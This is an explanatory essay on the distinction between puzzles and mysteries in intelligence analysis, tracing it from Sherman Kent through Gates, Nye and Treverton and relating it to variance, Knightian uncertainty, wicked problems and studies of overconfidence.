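# Puzzles and Mysteries in Intelligence and Risk Warning

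## What is the difference between a puzzle and a mystery, and who drew it?

Intelligence officers divide the questions that governments ask them into puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has an answer that the right information would reveal, whereas a mystery has no answer so far because the answer depends on many factors that have yet to interact. The distinction began as shorthand among officers at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), who spoke of "secrets" and "mysteries", and writers on medicine, oil and corporate fraud have since adopted it.

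The number of warheads on a Soviet SS-18 missile was a puzzle, because there was a definite answer that Soviet engineers knew and that a spy or a good enough sensor could in principle report. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, uses this example in *What Should We Expect of Intelligence?* The clearest example of a mystery comes from Joseph Nye, dean of Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and a former chairman of the same council. In the *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, given to a commission on American intelligence in January 1996, he asked whether Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, would still be in power a year later. Stealing Yeltsin's papers would not have helped because, as Nye said, "Yeltsin doesn't know the answer to that." Yeltsin won an election that summer and stayed in power, but in January the outcome was still undecided because Russians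 had not yet voted.

Intelligence services separate collection, which means gathering information from spies, satellites, intercepts or open sources such as newspapers, from analysis, which means deciding what the information means. In the early 1990s the CIA had a branch for each, the Directorate of Operations for collection and the Directorate of Intelligence for analysis. The National Intelligence Council brings together senior analysts from the CIA, the military and other departments. Its best-known product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a formal written judgment for senior policymakers in which analysts usually try to look into the future, according to Treverton (2018). Several of the people who spread the distinction between puzzles and mysteries held senior posts on this council, so they had a professional interest in what anyone can honestly write about the future.

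### From Kent's airfield to Yeltsin's future

Sherman Kent described the distinction before it had these names, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay about what analysts should mean by words such as "probable". Kent was a Yale historian who directed the council's predecessor, the Office of National Estimates, from 1952 to 1967. He imagined an officer reporting on a reconnaissance flight over the land of a people he called the Blanks. The officer first says that there is a new airfield at a certain spot, with a 10,000-foot runway. The camera recorded it, so this is as near to plain fact as intelligence gets. He then says that the airfield is "almost certainly" military, because only military aircraft stand on it and the support buildings look like those of known bases. This evidence makes him about 90 percent sure of something the Blanks already know. Finally, he says that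 the Blanks could lengthen the runways and turn the field into a strategic base, and that sooner or later they probably will. Kent pointed out that this last statement may concern something "no man alive can know", because the Blanks may not have decided yet.

In today's terms, the purpose of the airfield is a puzzle and its extension is a mystery. Kent also saw that an analyst may be unable to tell which kind of question he faces. In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "a serious possibility". If the Kremlin had already decided whether to attack, a spy might have brought the answer out of Moscow; otherwise, there was no answer yet to find. Kent could not say which was the case, but he thought that either way the estimators had to judge how likely an attack was and write that judgment so that readers understood it.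 His own odds were 65 to 35 in favour of an attack.

Kent can therefore hardly be called the originator of the distinction in its modern sense. He separated the knowable from the unknowable but applied the same methods to both, asking only for "a decent reticence before the unknowable". *Beacon and Warning*, a study of his career in the *Texas National Security Review*, presents him as expecting a science of prediction and believing that even geopolitics was knowable. The officials who took up the idea a generation later put more weight on the distinction, and thought that unknowable questions called for different staff, different sources and a different sort of answer.

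Robert Gates, one of these officials, was a career CIA analyst serving as deputy national security adviser when President George H. W. Bush nominated him to run the agency in 1991. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee at his confirmation hearings that secrets are "ultimately knowable, stealable", while mysteries are "those things where nobody knows what the answer is". The *Los Angeles Times*, in *CIA Nominee Says Mysteries Upstage Secrets*, reported these definitions and his claim that the number of mysteries was growing "geometrically" while the number of secrets fell just as fast. Gates gave no count of either, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them.

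Fritz Ermarth, then chairman of the National Intelligence Council, used the definitions as a rule for running an office. He spoke to the same newspaper for *Mysteries & Secrets*, a long article on the CIA published in April 1992. An analyst who needs a secret, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, can ask colleagues in collection to get it, but no amount of collection will reveal the future of Iran, because that question has "no known or knowable answer."

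Nye wrote on the subject in *Foreign Affairs*, in *Peering into the future* (1994). Jones (2009) cites that article in *Constructing Cassandra*, a doctoral thesis on the surprises that the CIA failed to foresee, as a source for the distinction, which he treats as accepted by both scholars and practitioners. In his 1996 testimony, Nye introduced it as something that he and others had said before. His version is useful because anyone can test whether the people they would steal the answer from know it.

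Gates asked whether anybody knows the answer, Ermarth whether anybody could know it, and Nye whether the target knows it. Yeltsin's prospects fall into the same category under all three wordings, but the difference matters for a question such as how much oil lies in an undrilled field. Nobody knows the figure or can steal it, so it counts as a mystery by Gates's wording, although a drilling crew could largely settle it.

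### Why the distinction spread when it did

The Soviet Union was falling apart while Gates testified to the senators, and its collapse changed what American policymakers wanted to know. *Defense Intelligence in a Disorderly World* describes Cold War intelligence as "preoccupied with secrets: learning theirs and protecting ours". In November 1991 Bush told twenty government agencies to say what they now needed from intelligence. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that they asked for more on the environment, health, ethnic strife, migration and economic trends, and gave appreciably less weight to military matters than before. Gates's first official act as director was to order ten quick estimates on the former Soviet Union. One task was to judge whether Russians would starve and, if they did, whether they would rise against Yeltsin. The CIA renamed its office of Soviet affairs, where the share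 of analysts working on military subjects fell from nearly two-thirds in 1988 to about a third.

The workload had changed, but the world itself had not necessarily become more mysterious. During the Cold War, revolution in Iran in 1978 was certainly a mystery, and a possible attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 may have been one. The *Los Angeles Times* article observed that the United States had become expert at reading its adversaries' mail but had repeatedly failed to read their minds, in Moscow, Hanoi, Tehran and Baghdad. Nye worded his point more carefully than Gates. He told the commission that a higher proportion of the questions policymakers *want answered* were now mysteries, which is a claim about demand. Mysteries had existed all along, but while the Soviet army stood in Germany, counting its tanks took priority.

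The CIA also had an institutional reason to stress mysteries. Its budget was shrinking by about 2 percent a year, and its workforce was due to fall by 15 percent over five years. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wanted to abolish it and give its analysis to the State Department and its paramilitary work to the Pentagon. Gates told the Senate that American intelligence had to change, and let people see it change, or face irrelevance and "growing sentiment for their dismantlement". The end of the Soviet Union left little need for an agency to count Soviet warheads, but there would always be mysteries to study. Gates vehemently denied that the CIA was looking for new missions to justify its existence. No document or confession shows that he was wrong, so the motive is an inference from the timing and from what the CIA stood to lose.

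The inference is also weaker than it looks, because the emphasis on mysteries could just as easily have hurt the agency. If spies cannot steal the answer, a government might ask why it should pay for them. Nye conceded to the commission that "a lot of the answer to mysteries is in first-rate journalism", and its chairman added that some must be in academia. Nye defended the CIA by saying that busy officials need somebody to distil all this and add the occasional stolen fact. He also argued that mysteries call for several teams of analysts with different leanings. He said State Department analysts tend towards optimism and the Pentagon's towards pessimism, with the CIA usually in between, and that the country could afford the duplication because analysis took less than a tenth of the intelligence budget. This supports keeping the CIA's analysts but does little to justify collection, which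 is far more expensive.

### What Treverton added

Many people now credit the distinction to Treverton. The blog Farnam Street, for example, presents it as his and quotes the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, whose 2007 *New Yorker* article "Open Secrets" expanded on it. This reputation comes from Treverton's essay *Risks and Riddles*, which *Smithsonian* magazine published in 2007, sixteen years after Gates had explained secrets and mysteries to the Senate. Treverton did not hide this history. *Making Sense of Transnational Threats*, a 2004 paper he wrote with Warren Fishbein for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, called puzzles and mysteries "familiar terminology in intelligence studies". The Butler Review, Britain's inquiry into intelligence on Iraqi weapons, used the older terms, "secrets" and "mysteries", in the same year.

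Treverton improved the vocabulary by replacing "secret", which implies an owner who is hiding something, with "puzzle", which implies only that an answer exists. Gates's definition misplaced the undrilled oil field, but Treverton correctly treats it as a matter for puzzle-solvers, writing that any individual field "has so much oil". The future of energy is a mystery because it depends on prices, growth and discoveries that have yet to happen. Treverton defined a mystery by this dependence on future events, not by what anyone knows. Because the new terms weren't tied to espionage, he could also apply them to a patient's health or the collapse of the energy company Enron.

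Intelligence puzzles seldom end as neatly as the jigsaw that the word "puzzle" brings to mind. American officials took a decade to find Osama bin Laden, and when they sent soldiers to his compound in 2011, participants in the decision put the odds that he was there at no better than six in ten. Treverton, who gives these figures, warns that puzzles are not necessarily easier than mysteries. The only difference is that a puzzle has a definite answer. Bin Laden either was in the house or was not, and the raiders would find out once they got inside.

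His second contribution was the claim, made in *Smithsonian*, that a mystery "cannot be answered; it can only be framed". Framing a mystery means identifying the factors that will shape the outcome and using how they have interacted before to judge how they might combine next. A 1990 National Intelligence Estimate, *The Deepening Crisis in the USSR*, did roughly this when it laid out four scenarios for the following year. Gates had been moving toward a similar approach. He wanted estimates to include a section on what would follow if the main judgment was wrong, and in *Time*'s *We See a World of More, Not Fewer Mysteries* he said that the CIA must help policymakers "think through the problems" as well as give them its best judgment.

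Analysts can judge how likely the possible outcomes of a mystery are. Kent put odds on an attack on Yugoslavia without knowing whether the Kremlin had decided anything. Fishbein and Treverton say that analysts can identify several possible outcomes of a mystery and rank them by likelihood. They are more pessimistic about a third category, complexities, which have too many possible causes and effects for that. "Only be framed" is defensible as the narrower claim that, before the event, no statement about a mystery can be the answer in the way that "ten warheads" can be the answer to a question about a missile.

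Treverton's third addition was the slogan that puzzle-solving is useful for detection and framing mysteries is necessary for prevention. He was thinking of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which set out after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to turn itself from a police force into something closer to an intelligence service. A detective starts with a crime that somebody has committed and the evidence of it, and the bureau can measure its success in arrests and convictions. An officer trying to prevent an attack has no crime to start from, and success means that no attack happens. If a year passes without one, the officer may have done well, been lucky, or guarded against an exaggerated threat. Treverton said that people will have to learn to live with this uncertainty.

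### Does the distinction excuse failure?

An official who has missed something important can excuse the failure by calling it a mystery, a question nobody could have answered. Gates faced that suspicion from the start. He had run the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, and critics at his hearings blamed him for getting the future of the Soviet Union wrong. He admitted that he had once thought the collapse of communism there "unthinkable". But when he spoke to *Time* as director, he admitted fault instead of claiming that the questions had been unanswerable. He said that every major intelligence failure of recent decades had happened because analysts accepted the conventional wisdom. His example was their belief, before the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, that Saddam Hussein would spend the next several years rebuilding Iraq.

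Others have been less careful. Jones collects the defences that former officials offered after the event. Richard Helms, a former CIA director and ambassador to Iran, said after the 1979 revolution that the participants themselves had not known it was coming, so he questioned whether more contacts among the clergy and the bazaar merchants would have given the CIA any warning. Ken Adelman, a Pentagon adviser, said in 2002 that neither the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev nor his security service, the KGB, had known how his reforms would play out, "so how could the CIA?"

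Both men were probably right about what the participants knew, but Jones objects that this settles much less than they supposed. In 1977 the CIA concluded in a sixty-page estimate on Iran that the Shah would take an active part in Iranian politics "well into the 1980s" and that there would be no radical change in the near future. Meanwhile Iranians were sending record sums of money abroad, *Le Monde* ran a series of articles on the Shah's troubles in the spring of 1978, and the French and Israeli services detected signs of revolution. An agency that issues a confident forecast about a mystery cannot credibly explain afterwards that mysteries do not permit forecasts. Jones does know in hindsight which warnings came true, and for every person who warned about Iran in 1978, someone else may have been equally alarmed about a regime that survived. Still, the CIA did not need proof that a revolution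 was coming to list it as a possibility.

The Soviet case is more awkward for the agency's defenders, because William Odom, the director of the National Security Agency, considered the possibility of collapse and then dismissed it. He wrote in 1987 that Gorbachev's programme, followed to its logical conclusion, would end in Gorbachev's political suicide and the collapse of the system. According to Treverton, Odom and others, including Gates, reasoned that Gorbachev could not want this and so could not intend to do what he said. Treverton holds that nobody could have known when the Soviet Union would fall. But he thinks critics could fairly have expected American intelligence to monitor the country's internal weaknesses earlier and better, and to offer some alternatives to the prevailing story of Soviet expansion. Jones takes a similar view, asking for adequate warning of what might happen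 rather than precision about mysteries. Used this way, the distinction still allows an intelligence service to be judged, but by a different standard.

The excuse is most harmful when applied to a puzzle, and Jones's main example is Treverton himself. In *Smithsonian*, Treverton wrote that the plan of the 11 September hijackers was a mystery until they boarded their aircraft. Jones replies that bin Laden knew in the summer of 2001 what his men were about to do, whereas the Shah in late 1978 did not know that he would fall, and Gorbachev in 1988 did not know that his country would break up. Treverton argues that terrorists shape their plans to the gaps in their enemy's defences, so the threat in general depends on what the defenders do next. That general threat is a mystery, but by that summer the particular plan existed and several people knew it, so it was a puzzle by Treverton's own definition.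 His pairing of mysteries with prevention therefore fails on the case that inspired it, because an officer who found the plan in August 2001 would have solved a puzzle and could have prevented the attack.

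## How can one tell which kind a question is?

Treverton and Jones put the hijackers' plan in different categories partly because writers on intelligence sort questions by at least three tests. Gates and Nye asked whether anybody knows the answer. Treverton's definition rests on whether the answer already exists or still depends on future events. But Treverton and Gladwell also took a shortage of information as the sign of a puzzle and a surplus as the sign of a mystery. The number of warheads on a Soviet missile is a puzzle by all three tests, so they are easy to mistake for a single test, but they give different answers on harder questions.

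### Where the tests conflict

Asking whether anybody knows the answer suits an agency that employs spies, because a spy can steal only what somebody knows. Gannon (1996), then the CIA's head of analysis, made much the same argument in *DDI Speech 3/20/96*, two months after Nye's testimony. His example of a secret was the specifications of a foreign government's new weapon. His examples of mysteries were whether Yeltsin would have another heart attack before the June election and whether Russia would become a democracy, and he thought trying to steal either answer was futile. Treverton's definition classifies all these cases the same way, but it classifies the undrilled oil field differently.

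The amount of information is a less reliable guide. Treverton wrote in Smithsonian magazine that a lack of information frustrates puzzle-solvers, while mysteries often arise from too much information. He gave the shortage as the reason Washington spent billions of dollars on satellites. Gladwell agreed in a passage quoted on the blog Isegoria. He called bin Laden's whereabouts a puzzle because nobody close to bin Laden had talked. He called what would happen in Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein a mystery, which he thought was hard because analysts had too much information.

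But many mysteries come with very little information. Nye suggested to the commission that perhaps 90 percent of what helps with a mystery about North Korea might have to come from clandestine sources, compared with 10 percent for the environment or AIDS. He was guessing at the figures, but North Korea's future is still a mystery even though the country is closed. Puzzles can also come with a surplus of information. Treverton mentions in his 2009 book, *Intelligence for an Age of Terror*, that California's motor-vehicle records held the real addresses of September 11 hijackers. Finding those addresses was a puzzle because an address is a fact, even when it is stored among millions of others.

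This explains how Treverton came to call the hijackers' plan a mystery. His reason, given in *Smithsonian*, was that "noise", meaning too many other threat reports, had buried the clues. He had defined a mystery by its dependence on future events, but he classified the plan by how hard it was to pick out. Gladwell mixed the tests too. *Puzzles vs. Mysteries* (2007), a blog post on his article, quotes him on why mysteries are murky: sometimes the information is inadequate, sometimes people are not clever enough to make sense of it, and sometimes "the question itself cannot be answered". Only the last reason separates a mystery from a puzzle, because inadequate information is the usual trouble with puzzles and people can misread the evidence on any question.

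Gladwell's main example, Enron, contains questions of both kinds. The company claimed revenues of $111 billion in 2000, but a few financial analysts noticed that its profits depended on events that had not yet happened and that it was taking in almost no cash. According to Treverton's account in *Smithsonian*, a summary of just one set of Enron's deals would have filled more than a hundred thousand pages. Whether the profits would ever arrive was a mystery by any test. But Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007) reports an objection from the *New York Times* columnist Joe Nocera. Enron's executives had hidden the true state of its broadband business. On one conference call, Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive, skipped the remarks about its troubles in his prepared script. Nocera argued that investors could not have discovered the lie however closely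 they read the accounts. The state of that business was therefore a puzzle, because the executives knew the answer.

| Question | Does anybody know? | Does the answer exist yet? | Too little information or too much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on a Soviet SS-18 | Yes: puzzle | Yes: puzzle | Too little: puzzle |
| Oil in an undrilled field | No: mystery | Yes: puzzle | Too little: puzzle |
| The hijackers' plan, August 2001 | Yes: puzzle | Yes: puzzle | Too much: mystery |
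| The state of Enron's broadband business | Yes: puzzle | Yes: puzzle | Too little, because executives hid it: puzzle |
| Whether Enron's claimed profits would arrive | No: mystery | No: mystery | Too much: mystery |
| The future of North Korea | No: mystery | No: mystery | Too little: puzzle |

The best of the three tests is whether the answer already exists, because the result does not change when an informant dies or a filing system improves. The question must be worded precisely, though. In August 2001, "What have the hijackers planned?" had an answer, but "Will they succeed?" did not, because the police might have arrested them or one of them might have backed out. A vague question about "the plot" could fit either category.

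Whether a question is a puzzle or a mystery also depends on when it is asked. By Treverton's definition, the question of who would win the final round of the Russian election in July 1996 changed from a mystery to a puzzle when the polls closed. The result then existed, although nobody knew it until officials had counted the ballots.

Treverton offers another rule of thumb in his 2009 book, that mysteries are typically about people, not things. The rule often works, but bin Laden's whereabouts were a puzzle even though the question was about a person. Next month's weather is a mystery, though it is about air and water.

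### How much of a question is a mystery?

Many questions depend partly on existing facts and partly on events that have not happened yet. Nye told the commission that Iran might need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon with its own capabilities. Analysts could base that estimate on Iran's existing facilities. But the Soviet Union had just broken up, and Nye warned that analysts might have to revise the estimate dramatically if nuclear material and experts reached Iran through black markets. A spy inside the Iranian programme could have reported on its equipment but not on deals that nobody had made yet.

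The difference between a puzzle and a mystery is therefore one of degree, and a standard result in probability theory makes it exact. Statisticians measure uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. For a yes-or-no question, count "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If the probability of "yes" is p, the variance is p × (1 − p). It is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the odds are even. The law of total variance then divides the uncertainty in two:

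total variance = expected variance left after learning the information + variance that the information explains

If Y is the answer to a question and I is all the information that anyone could obtain, then Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | I)] + Var(E[Y | I]). The first term on the right is the residual uncertainty, which no amount of collection would remove. It is zero in a pure puzzle and equals Var(Y) in a pure mystery.

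Suppose analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that a certain shed holds a missile. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the answer is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A perfect photograph of the inside would show whether the missile is there, and either way the variance would fall to 0.

Suppose the analysts also give a president a 60 percent chance of still being in office in a year. The best possible intelligence might include his private polls, his doctor's notes and the opinions of his generals. Good news would raise the estimate to 70 percent and bad news would lower it to 50, and the two are equally likely. (They have to average 60, because analysts who expected the news to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.) The remaining variance is 0.21 after good news and 0.25 after bad news, so bad news leaves the analysts slightly less certain than before. The average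 is 0.23, which means the intelligence explains only 0.01 of the original 0.24, or about 4 percent.

Gannon's two mysteries also differ in degree. Stealing Yeltsin's medical file might have helped a good deal in predicting whether he would have a heart attack by June, though it would not have settled the question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts put the risk at 20 percent, a variance of 0.16. The file has a one-in-four chance of showing badly damaged arteries, which would raise the risk to 50 percent. Otherwise the risk falls to 10 percent. The average remaining variance is 0.13, so the file explains 0.03, nearly a fifth of the total. Probably no document in Moscow would have explained as much about whether Russia would become a democracy.

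Analysts can't measure these shares in practice, because they would have to guess what the missing information might reveal before seeing any of it. The calculation is still useful when two people disagree about whether a question is a mystery, because to do it each must state what they think a perfect spy would find.

### Is every mystery a puzzle to someone with enough data?

Engineers and statisticians make a similar distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Uncertainty about how a fair coin will land is aleatory before the toss. It becomes epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, because lifting the hand would then settle the matter. The odds are even in both cases, so one cannot tell from the probability alone which kind of question it is.

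A puzzle is uncertain only for epistemic reasons, while a mystery has a large aleatory part and usually some ignorance as well. Analysts judging the president's chances lack his polls and his doctor's notes, and they may also misunderstand how elections work in his country. Study can reduce that ignorance, but it doesn't make the outcome any less open.

A determinist will object that chance of this sort is only ignorance. The coin's speed and spin decide how it lands, and on this view the state of every voter's brain in January decides how the country votes in June. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of every particle and could calculate the whole future, so that nothing would be a mystery to it. The weather seems to support him, since it follows physical laws. Yet Treverton, when he was at the National Intelligence Council, took comfort that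 forecasters "replete with data, theory and history" could not predict it.

The usual reply is that what matters is the information people can obtain before they have to decide, and no government has access to an intellect like the one Laplace imagined. This reply is sound, and it does not depend on whether the universe is deterministic. It also explains why moving a deadline can change whether a question is a puzzle or a mystery. A government that must decide today whether to evacuate a coast next month faces something close to a mystery. If it can wait until the storm is a day away, it will know most of what it needs.

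As a definition, however, the reply is too broad. Some facts exist but cannot be obtained in time, and a government without them is no better informed than if they did not exist. Before the 2011 raid, for example, US officials could not confirm that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound.

The people living in the compound knew whether bin Laden was there. American officials had combined several kinds of collection and analysis to find the house, but still put the odds that he was there at no better than six in ten. At exactly six in ten, the variance is 0.24, the same as for the missile shed and the president. If questions were classified only by the information officials had before the decision, bin Laden's presence would count as a mystery, and the word would no longer separate questions that no one can answer yet from those that someone already can.

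Applying the law of total variance twice avoids this, because it splits the uncertainty into three parts. The first is what officials can remove with information they can get in time. The second would disappear if they had facts that exist but that they can't get. The third will remain until the events in question happen. On the eve of the raid, if no more information was going to come in, the whole 0.24 was in the second part. For the imaginary president, good spies could remove 0.01, and 0.23 is in the third part.

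An official with a deadline has to act at 60 percent for either kind of question, but the possible actions differ. A new informant or a better sensor might have settled whether bin Laden was in the compound, and soldiers who went in would find out within minutes. No raid could reveal whether a president will survive the coming year. Waiting for better evidence would also have been risky, because bin Laden could have moved. Treverton wrote in *Smithsonian* that a missing piece of a puzzle "usually remains valuable the next" day, which is true of a missile's design but less so of a fugitive's location.

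Treverton himself does not always distinguish facts that analysts cannot reach from facts that are not yet settled. Commenting in *Review of Sensemaking* on David Moore's book about analysis, Treverton (2011) imagines American intelligence failing to get the full picture of Soviet missiles, so that "puzzle became mystery". But the Soviet Union had a definite number of missiles whether or not anyone in Washington could count them. The analysts would still have faced a puzzle, which a defector with the figures might have solved.

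A puzzle is a question whose answer somebody could read or observe, at least in principle. The number of warheads on a missile is written down somewhere, and an engineer can count them. Nobody in January can look up the result of a June election, even if determinists are right that the state of the world has already fixed it. They would have to calculate it from the condition of millions of people and everything that was going to affect them. Only Laplace's intellect could do that, so for practical purposes the election result is a different kind of question from a puzzle.

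### What if a leader has not decided?

Governments often want to know what a foreign leader intends, but they may be unable to tell from outside whether the leader has decided anything yet, as Kent found with Yugoslavia in 1951.

The plotters of the August 1991 coup against Gorbachev may not have decided to act until the last moment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gates Admits CIA Errors on USSR* reported a speech the following May in which Gates defended the CIA. He said the agency had not predicted when the coup would come, but neither had Gorbachev or Yeltsin, and the plotters themselves had indicated that they "decided to act at the last minute". If that is true, a spy among them a week earlier could have reported anger and perhaps some preparations, but not a date. Both the plotters and Gates had reasons to tell it this way, however. The plotters faced charges of treason, and a hasty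 decision would look less serious in court than a long conspiracy. Gates was answering critics of his agency. His argument also excuses only the failure to predict the date. He claimed that the CIA had warned repeatedly since 1989 that the old order was increasingly likely to collapse, and it could give that warning without knowing what the plotters intended.

The Los Angeles Times reported in 1992 that Gates and his advisers considered the mysteries of Saddam Hussein's mind far more important to American security than the number of tanks in a Czech division. Yet much of what is in a leader's mind is not a mystery in Treverton's sense. What Saddam believed about his neighbours on a given day was a fact, and he might have told someone. But he may not have known how he would respond to an ultimatum that nobody had yet delivered. People predict their own behaviour badly, and a leader who sincerely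 intends to stand firm may give way when faced with military force. Intelligence about present intentions therefore reduces uncertainty about future actions but does not remove it. It helps more when the action is close and the leader can carry it out alone, and less when the action depends on generals, allies or voters.

### What the variance formula leaves out

The formula assumes that learning about a question does not change its answer. That is reasonable for a missile in a shed, but less so for an opponent who watches what the defenders do. Suppose analysts learn that a terrorist group has a 60 percent chance of attacking a certain railway station. The police put guards there, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the group starts looking at an airport. The 60 percent figure was correct only until someone acted on it. Analysts would need a separate probability for each thing the defenders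 might do, and the law of total variance does not provide those probabilities.

Treverton argues in his 2009 book that terrorists adapt in this way far more than the Soviet Union did. He quotes former defense secretary Harold Brown on the nuclear competition: "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." As a first approximation, analysts could assume that Washington's actions would not change Moscow's. Terrorists fit their methods to their target's weaknesses, so a government that wants to know how it might be attacked must also study its own airports and borders. Treverton points out that many countries forbid their foreign intelligence services to examine the home front.

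A formula for variance also needs a complete list of outcomes. Fishbein and Treverton describe the charge that analysts before September 2001 were so concerned with bombs on aircraft that they overlooked the aircraft as a bomb. An analyst who lists two possibilities can assign them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent and calculate how much a spy would help. If a third possibility occurs, the calculation was wrong from the beginning, and the analyst could not have found the error by checking the arithmetic.

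Variance also does not reflect how much an outcome matters. An event with a 1 percent chance has a variance of about 0.01, less than a twentieth of the variance for an event with a 60 percent chance. Ranking questions by variance would therefore place a probable cabinet reshuffle above a small chance of nuclear war. The formula is useful for estimating how much information could help, but a government has to decide separately which questions deserve its attention.

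### Complexities, wicked problems and Knight's uncertainty

Treverton's third category, complexities, covers questions where even the list of possible outcomes is in doubt. He borrowed the term from Dave Snowden, a management theorist, and describes complexities as mysteries without history or shape. In an ordinary mystery, such as an election, analysts know the main actors and have seen similar contests before, whereas a complexity involves many small actors who respond to shifting circumstances and need not repeat any established pattern. His usual example is terrorist groups that form, split and re-form, though Fishbein and Treverton add that battlefields and crisis diplomacy between states can behave the same way.

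Complexities are probably not a separate kind of question. Fishbein and Treverton set them apart because they have too many possible causes and too little reliable data, but that could be true of any mystery that people understand badly. For example, a group that shows no clear pattern in its first year may show one by its fifth.

Snowden's more useful addition is that making sense of a complex environment requires probing it, as Phil Williams, a professor of security studies at the University of Pittsburgh, describes it in the same *Review of Sensemaking*. Williams thinks police forces are good at this. They run sting operations, infiltrate criminal organisations and let illegal shipments go through under watch to see who collects them. There may be no fact about whether a smuggler would sell to a particular buyer until the police create it by making the offer. "Obtainable information" therefore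 has to include what people can learn by acting, as well as what they can steal or photograph.

Probing is harder with what planners call wicked problems, which Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described in 1973 in "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning". *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity* (Conklin, 2001) gives a shortened list of their features. Each attempt to solve a wicked problem has lasting consequences. In Rittel's words, "One cannot build a freeway to see how it works." Yet people do not understand the problem until they have tried to solve it, and they never reach a point where they can say they have finished. Solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong, and those affected will judge them differently. Each problem is essentially unique, and nobody supplies a list of options.

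Conklin's examples of wicked problems include whether to route a highway through a city or around it, and how to deal with violence in schools. Treverton remarks that people sometimes call complexities wicked problems, but the two ideas concern different difficulties. Whether Yeltsin would be in power in January 1997 was a mystery with an agreed wording, and the answer was certain to be known when that month came. Waiting won't settle where the highway should go, because residents and drivers want different things from it. Rittel and Webber's account of wicked problems includes disagreement about values and about what the problem is, neither of which appears in Treverton's definition of a mystery. Conklin admits that the features describe wicked problems more than they define them, so they are not a strict test.

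The economist Frank Knight made an earlier distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people can work out the odds, either by reasoning, as with dice, or from a record of similar cases. He used "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that no such record exists and people have only their judgment. In one of his examples, some champagne bottles burst, but a producer who knows roughly what proportion will burst can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a larger factory has no comparable figures.

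Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is easy to confuse with the one between puzzles and mysteries, but puzzles and mysteries can each involve either risk or uncertainty. Whether a particular house will burn down next year is a mystery by Treverton's definition, since the fire has not happened, yet an insurer with records of thousands of similar houses can calculate the odds. Bin Laden's presence in the compound was a puzzle, since he was either there or not, but nobody had records of similar compounds from which to calculate the odds, so the estimate of six in ten was a judgment.

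## Does collecting more information help with a mystery?

The amount of information does not distinguish puzzles from mysteries, but Gladwell's claim that mysteries suffer from too much information could still be useful as advice. An analyst who already has plenty of material on a mystery might gain nothing from more, or might become more confident without judging any better. Psychologists have tested this idea by studying people's judgments about racehorses, football teams and a man called Joseph Kidd.

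### Horse races and a case history

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, brought this research to intelligence analysts. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) republished articles he had written for them between 1978 and 1986. In one chapter, *Do You Really Need More Information?*, he questioned whether a lack of information is the main obstacle to accurate judgment. His chief example came from *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (1973), a talk the psychologist Paul Slovic gave to a meeting of investment researchers in California.

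Slovic's team at the Oregon Research Institute chose eight expert handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races for betting. Each picked the 5 variables he would most want from a list of 88, such as the weight a horse would carry and the number of days since its last race. He then picked the 10, 20 and 40 he would want if he could have more. The researchers gave him real data from 40 past races without identifying the horses. He predicted the first five finishers in each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 items of information, and said how confident he was each time.

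Stuart Oskamp had done something similar with a case history in "Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments" (1965). Heuer describes Oskamp's 32 judges as psychologists, but only eight were clinical psychologists and the rest were students. The judges read about the life of Joseph Kidd, a fairly ordinary young man, in four instalments, and after each one they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his personality and behaviour. Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20 percent.

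| Study | Information so far | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic, winner of the race | 5 items | 17% | 19% |
| | 10 items | 17% | 24% |
| | 20 items | about 17% | between the figures for 10 and 40 items |
| | 40 items | 17% | over 30% |
| Oskamp, questions about Kidd | Brief outline | 26% | 33% |
| | Childhood added | 23% | 39% |
| | School and college added | 28% | 46% |
| | Army service and later life added | 28% | 53% |

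Collins gives the percentages for the horse races in *Additional information*, a set of notes on decision-making. Each race had ten horses, so the handicappers did better than chance, and with five items of information they estimated their accuracy about right. With 40 items they picked no more winners than with five, but expected to pick nearly twice as many as they did.

That mistake can be expensive. Suppose a bookmaker offers 3 to 1 on a horse, so a winning one-dollar bet earns three dollars. A handicapper who gives the horse a 30 percent chance expects to make 20 cents on each dollar. If such horses win 17 percent of the time, he will lose an average of 32 cents instead. With only five items of information, he would have been 19 percent confident and turned the bet down. The extra information did not make his prediction worse, but it raised his confidence enough that he placed the bet.

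Three of the eight handicappers became less accurate as they received more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. These individual results may mean very little, because 17 percent of 40 races is about seven winners, and one more or fewer changes the score by 2.5 points. A small gain is possible even though the average stayed flat. The rise in confidence is more convincing, since it happened to all eight. Slovic also had handicappers judge races twice and found that they contradicted themselves more often when they had more information. But the study was still under way when he gave the talk, and Heuer, who used it years later, cited only an unpublished manuscript.

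Oskamp's judges also became more settled in their opinions. They changed about 13 of their 25 answers after the second instalment but only about eight after the last, although their scores had hardly moved. They did only a little better than guessing at every stage, so the case history may not have contained the answers.

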